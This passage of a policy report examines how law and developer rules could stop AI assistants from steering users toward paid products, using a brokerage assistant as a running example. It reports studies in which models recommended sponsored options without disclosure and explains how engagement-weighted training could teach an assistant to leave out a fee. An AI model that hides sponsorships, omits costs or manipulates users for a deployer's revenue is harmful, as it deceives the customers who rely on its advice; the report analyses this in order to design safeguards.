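Francesco Salvi, one of the researchers behind that experiment, told Swissinfo that without structural separation and outside auditors who can inspect the model, it is hard to trust that a chatbot won't try to manipulate people. Separation is harder to maintain when an assistant completes sales, because it has to know something about the seller. Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* reports that OpenAI is developing ad formats meant to encourage purchases and bookings. *The Persuasion Pipeline*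 (Kopp, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, lists payment systems from OpenAI and Google that let people buy without leaving the conversation.

Separation can also fail when the available options are biased. If the brokerage offers only the funds that pay it, an assistant that doesn't know about the payments will give honest advice about a bad selection. Separation doesn't remove the incentive to prolong conversations either. Deployers also have a commercial reason to object, because an ad that looks like an ad persuades fewer people and so is worth less to the advertiser.

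### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty could require the deployer to put the user's interests ahead of its own and let the deployer decide how. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has long argued that companies that collect intimate information from people who depend on them, which he calls *information fiduciaries*, should owe those people duties like those of doctors and lawyers. His argument seems stronger for assistants than for the social networks he mostly had in mind, because people ask assistants for advice.

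Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against imposing a duty of loyalty to users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe a duty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money from advertising, loyalty to users would conflict with that duty every day, and Khan and Pozen expected the duty to users to be so weak that it would mainly protect the company's image. They preferred rules that change how such companies make money.

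Britain has had a rule of that kind for human financial advisers since the end of 2012. They cannot take commission from the companies whose retail investments they recommend, so customers pay them directly. A 2014 review for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell after the ban, which suggests that the commissions had influenced the advice. Critics say the ban also made advice too expensive for people with small savings. This objection is weaker for AI assistants, which can serve another customer at very little cost.

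A duty of loyalty would be too broad if it covered every assistant, including a shop's. It makes more sense where the deployer invites people to rely on its assistant for advice about money, health or law, or where the assistant presents itself as working for the user. The duty should also bind the company, because telling a model to be loyal doesn't prove that it will be. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interests but kept the prompt's request to favour sponsors, some models recommended the sponsor more often.

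A duty of loyalty would forbid the brokerage's line about featured funds, even when the funds cost the same. A *best-interest rule* based only on outcomes might allow it, because the customer loses nothing. The stricter duty is easier to enforce in one respect, because an auditor would only have to show that the payment changed the advice, not that the customer ended up worse off.

### Limits on training

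None of these remedies address an assistant that learned to steer users because its training rewarded it for doing so. A regulator could ban engagement signals from training, cap their weight, or require companies to balance them with longer-term measures.

A cap is less protective than it sounds. In the example of the customer who asks what her fund costs, a complete reply competes with a partial one that tempts her to write back. Let *a* be the complete reply's advantage in quality, as raters see it, and *b* the partial reply's advantage in the chance that she continues. With weight *w* on continuing, the partial reply earns the higher reward when

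*w* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.25, so a cap of 0.1 would protect her. But if the raters barely notice that the $10 fee is missing, and *a* is only 0.02, the threshold drops to about 0.06 and an assistant trained at the cap will learn to leave the fee out. A cap therefore gives customers the least protection where omissions are hardest to spot, which is also where customers need it most.

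A ban on optimizing for engagement would set *w* to zero, but it would have to cover more than the reward. Meta used its predictions of whether people would continue a conversation to select training examples, and judged new versions by a week of engagement. A company could obey a ban on engagement rewards and still do both. A brokerage that rents its model could test 50 system prompts on its customers and keep the one that produces the most trades, without training anything. The ban should cover any use of engagement to decide how an assistant talks, but still let companies count their users.

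Companies object that they learn what people find useful from engagement, but a ban limited to advice on money and health would still let them use engagement data for coding tools. Measures of users' long-term welfare could replace some of the lost information. So far, support for these measures comes mainly from reasoning and simulated users, since no company has published a trial in which it trained an assistant on long-term welfare and compared the results for real customers.

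A more modest step would be to make companies disclose what they reward their AI systems for. Center for Humane Technology (2025), an advocacy group, wants rules that go beyond labelling ads and also require transparency about the signals these systems optimise for. Disclosing *w* would mainly help regulators, who could ask a company why it isn't zero, since customers could do little with the number.

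### Outside audits

A rule about payments or rewards protects users only to the extent that compliance can be checked, so an auditor would need a legal right to see the company's prompts, contracts and training rewards. The company could deposit each new prompt with the auditor on the day it takes effect, which would make it hard to alter the record later.

The auditor can also have a conflict of interest, depending on who pays it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that before the mortgage crisis, firms hired and fired the agencies that rated their bonds. If the brokerage chose its own auditor, the auditor would have a similar reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead and charge the industry for them.

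New York City's law on hiring software shows how an audit requirement can fail. Since 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. It couldn't determine whether the rest had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered. A law on AI assistants that applied only to "recommendations" would similarly let deployers avoid it by deciding that their assistants' nudges don't qualify.

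Audits can make other remedies work better. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure helped more when clients could punish biased advisers or learned over many rounds how biased they were. They thought neither was practical for most real advice, because clients rarely discover the bias. An auditor who published how much each brokerage's payments changed its advice would give clients the feedback they lack. The auditor could publish the measured difference and keep the prompts confidential, to address the objection companies will raise about exposing trade secrets.

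### American law

No American federal law deals specifically with commercial steering by assistants. The most general law that applies is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, and leaving out information can count as deception. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof that the company meant harm.

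The closest precedent is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told visitors that its rankings were objective, but the FTC alleged that companies could buy better positions. LendEDU agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000. In 2023, FTC staff applied the same principle to generative AI, advising companies that people should know if an answer steers them towards a particular product because of a commercial relationship.

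Section 5 could therefore apply to the brokerage's assistant, especially if the brokerage advertised it as impartial. The Act exempts banks but not brokers, although the SEC and FINRA usually police brokers. A clear notice about the payments would weaken a deception case, even if it did little to help customers. The FTC would then have to prove unfairness, and the brokerage would reply that customers could easily have said no. Section 5 alone also rarely allows a fine for a first violation. In the Amazon case, the FTC could also rely on a separate law about online subscriptions.

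In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how their companion chatbots affect children. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use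 them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

The law almost certainly would not apply to the brokerage's assistant. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. If the assistant began asking customers about their evenings and remembering the answers, the brokerage would find it harder to claim that exclusion.

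Because the SEC withdrew its proposal, the existing duties on brokers and investment advisers are still the strongest US protection for the customer with the index fund.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming the problem. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions hold together:

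- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

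Because of the words "or has that effect", a company can't escape the ban by showing that nobody planned the harm. The main obstacle to applying the ban is that the harm must be significant. The Act's preamble includes harm to financial interests but adds that lawful, common commercial practices such as advertising aren't manipulation in themselves. The ban wouldn't cover an assistant that prefers one of two identical funds. It probably wouldn't cover one that costs each customer a few euros a year either, although the text also mentions harm to groups and doesn't settle how small losses add up. It could cover an assistant that talked a frightened customer into betting her savings on contracts for difference. A payday lender's assistant that targeted people who had just gambled away their money might fall under the Act's separate ban on exploiting a person's economic situation.

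The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold and a narrower scope. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not significant harm results. But the law defines an *online platform* as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. A brokerage's assistant that talks with users privately doesn't fit that definition. Article 25 also leaves out practices that the EU's consumer and data protection laws already cover.

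Those older laws may matter more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to nearly any business that deals with consumers. It bans misleading omissions that would change a typical consumer's decision, and it bans showing search results without clearly disclosing that a company paid for a higher position. A court would have to decide whether an assistant's list of three funds counts as search results. EU investment law also requires brokers to act in their clients' best interests.

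A newer directive on financial services sold at a distance extends a ban much like Article 25's to the websites and apps where people sign financial contracts. It also gives customers who deal with a chatbot the right to ask for a human. Member states had to apply it from June 2026. The directive covers the brokerage when a customer opens an account, but it may not cover each later trade, because for a continuing service it generally applies only to the initial agreement.

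The European Commission intends to close some of the remaining gaps with a Digital Fairness Act on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so the Act doesn't yet protect the brokerage's customers.

Kopp argues that existing rules fit conversational AI badly because they assume that advertisements are recognisable and that users read a notice and consent. This is partly true of the European laws. They can punish a harmful outcome or a misleading screen, but an assistant that makes many customers slightly poorer through friendly, accurate conversation could avoid most of these laws.

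### The developers' own rules

Companies that build AI models also limit what a deployer can make an assistant do. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models (which OpenAI calls *developers*) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever the businesses allow. Most rules are defaults that businesses and users can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

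Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged, so the examples in the previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), are still a reasonable guide to what a deployer may do. In one, the model should comply when a shop tells it not to mention other stores unless asked and to steer customers back to the shop's own products. In another, a user with little money asks whether to upgrade from the free version of ChatGPT, and the model should say that the free version may be enough.

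OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI on their own initiative, and no deployer can override that rule. It does not forbid them to pursue a deployer's revenue, because selling the deployer's products counts as following instructions. The brokerage could probably tell the model to bring up its featured funds, but it could not tell the model to invent returns, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

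Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares a deployer to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Deployers may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn Claude against them. The brokerage could therefore restrict Claude to discussing its own funds, but it could not have Claude create false urgency or exploit a customer's fears to get her to trade.

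| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own profit | The model may not pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI | Anthropic's interests get no special weight in Claude's advice |
| Advertising | Labelled ads beside ChatGPT's answers on cheaper plans | No ads or paid product placement in Claude |
| Engagement | The model may not undermine users' relationships with other people | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted person who cares about the user is |
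| Secrecy | Deployers may keep their instructions confidential, but the model should refuse to answer rather than lie | Much the same |

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its own Claude products. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to prolong conversations, and said it would explain its reasons if it changed course. That promise doesn't cover other companies' products built on Claude. A brokerage that uses Claude to advise customers can still take money from fund companies, and the constitution is then the only safeguard against that money influencing the advice.

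As written, Anthropic's rule against working against users protects the brokerage's customers better than OpenAI's default of objectivity, which a deployer can switch off. Neither document makes clear whether the assistant may recommend a slightly more expensive fund if it does so politely and accurately. Written rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. In tests by Wu and colleagues, which predate the October 2026 Model Spec, models from both companies often brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship.

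Google and Meta have published less on this question. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app deal mainly with dangerous or offensive content. Meta announced in 2025 that in most countries it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see, leaving out topics such as health and religion. The announcement does not cover what a deployer may tell a model to recommend.

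Outsiders can only partly check these rules. They can read the documents and test a model with their own prompts, as Wu and colleagues did, but they can't see the brokerage's instructions to the model, which both companies let deployers keep secret. They also can't see whether the developer's training rewarded the behaviour its rules describe. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but this standard covers the model's behaviour and doesn't commit OpenAI to dropping thumbs-up ratings from its training rewards.

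OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. This is honest, but it makes the Spec hard to enforce. If an outside test finds a model pushing ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI can call it a known imperfection, and the tester can't tell whether that is true.
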